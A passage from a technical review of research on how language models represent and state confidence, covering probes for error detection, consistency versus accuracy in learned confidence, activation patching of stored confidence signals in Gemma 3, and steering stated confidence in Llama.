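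A probe may also detect whether the model has recalled something, regardless of whether it is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors based on knowledge associated with the subject from errors with no such basis. Naming Chicago as the capital of Illinois would be an error of association, while making up a birthplace for an unknown person would have no basis. The model's internal states for errors of association largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods did not work on them. Errors without such a basis formed separate clusters that were easy to detect. If this is right, probes should be weakest at detecting confident misconceptions, the errors people would most like to catch.

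It would also explain some of the failures to transfer. Not knowing the answer to a trivia question and making a slip in a calculation leave different traces in the model, so a probe trained to detect one need not detect the other. Kale found that predictors trained on one factual dataset worked on another but did much worse on mathematics.

### Correct or merely consistent?

A model that gives the same answer every time can be consistently right or consistently wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested which of the two a trained confidence estimate follows. Their measure of consistency depends on the entropy H of the probabilities that a model gives to the M options of a question:

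consistency = 1 − H / log M

Suppose a model gives one option in a four-option question a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Consistency is 0.88 whichever option has the 0.97. The probability assigned to the correct option is 0.97 if the model's top option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

The researchers trained ten open models to predict, before answering, the probability they would give to the correct option. The training both adjusted the models with LoRA and fitted a linear probe at the last layer, so the results describe what a model can learn about itself, not what an unmodified layer contains. On test questions, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and the probability they gave to the correct option was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after.

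On medical and general science questions, the trained estimates correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions about topics absent from its training set, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Many questions that the model reliably got wrong received high confidence. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

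The estimates followed accuracy on arithmetic, apparently because the test questions there were much more like the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic were given medical or science questions, their estimates followed consistency instead. Across individual questions, the estimate was closer to accuracy when the training data contained similar questions and closer to consistency when it didn't. The estimates also began to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy. Yax and colleagues infer that models learn a general way to estimate how concentrated their own answers are, and separately learn which familiar kinds of question they tend to get right.

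Results from a probe in the middle of the network support this distinction. Its estimates still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy. A middle layer, which has no access to the final logits, can therefore still contain a signal of how settled the coming answer is. Miao and Ungar's label, the share of 50 sampled answers that are right, doesn't rule out this signal, because a competent model tends to be right on the questions it answers consistently.

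Probes trained on right-or-wrong labels need a similar test. The most informative questions are those where the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. If a probe scores these answers the same as consistent, correct ones, it adds no information about correctness beyond what repeated sampling provides.

### How a model computes the confidence it states

When a model states its confidence after answering, it may assess the answer only when the prompt asks for a rating, or it may store an assessment earlier and then retrieve it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, stores its assessment before it is asked for a rating.

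The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a newline, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. The newline comes before the instructions, so the model's state there can't depend on the request for a rating. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must already have information at the newline that it later uses.

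The patching experiment used answers the model had rated with high confidence. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original state at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the newline recovered part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. Restoring the token just after the newline had no effect. The important result is the earlier recovery at the newline, because the late recovery at the colon is expected, given that the model predicts its rating from there.

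Other interventions gave similar layers:

| Intervention | At the newline | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a high- or low-confidence direction | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 |
| Restoring the original state | Strongest at layer 25 | Rises sharply after layer 30 |
| Swapping in the state from another question | Strongest at layer 26 | Later layers |
| Blocking attention, with a shorter prompt | From the newline to the answer: layers 22–28 | From the colon to the newline: layers 30–36 |

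In the swap experiment, replacing the newline state of a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so inserting a state from another question doesn't fully explain the change. The effect could still be indirect, since the inserted state might encode that a subject is obscure, and later layers might compute a low rating from that.

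In the attention experiment, preventing the colon from attending to the newline changed about 21 percent of ratings, while preventing it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10 percent, no more than a control. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention to the newline had no special effect, perhaps because the information can also travel through the more than 100 tokens in between. The newline is therefore an important place where the information is stored, but possibly not the only one. The finding about the newline also replicated in Qwen2.5-7B, on other datasets, and in most of the tests on a reasoning model.

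### Why stated confidence and correctness come apart

The stored signal contains more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10 percent of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, while the newline state at layer 40 explained 38 percent. Intervening at the position where the model predicts the first word of its answer did not affect the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model computes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

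Although Gemma's stated confidence is a richer assessment than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Some of the extra variance in the ratings must therefore come from things that don't help predict correctness, such as a tendency to rate certain topics highly. Probes also found information about correctness at positions where steering and patching had no effect on the rating, including the token just after the newline, so the model can contain information about its errors that doesn't affect the rating.

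Miao and Ungar compared the directions that probes found for accuracy and for stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They argue that this separation explains why models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated even though their internal states contain better information about accuracy.

But perpendicular directions can carry related signals. If every state has the form (s, s), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but give the same reading. The result also depends on the kind of probe. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average states, which better show how the state moves with each label, the cosine at layer 21 was +0.26. When the prompt asked for an answer and a rating together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. The relation between the two signals therefore depends on the prompt and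 isn't a fixed property of the model's layers.

Their intervention gives firmer evidence that the confidence direction affects the rating. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B's state at layer 24 raised the average stated confidence on mathematics from 45 to 86 percent, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18 percent. When the model solved the problem and stated its confidence in the same run, this kind of steering also reduced its accuracy. Miao and Ungar therefore used two runs. In the first, a probe estimated the chance of a right answer, and in the second, steering moved the stated confidence towards that estimate. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. The researchers supplied the link between the internal estimate and the stated number, so the improvement shows that the estimate is useful but not that the unmodified model relies on it.
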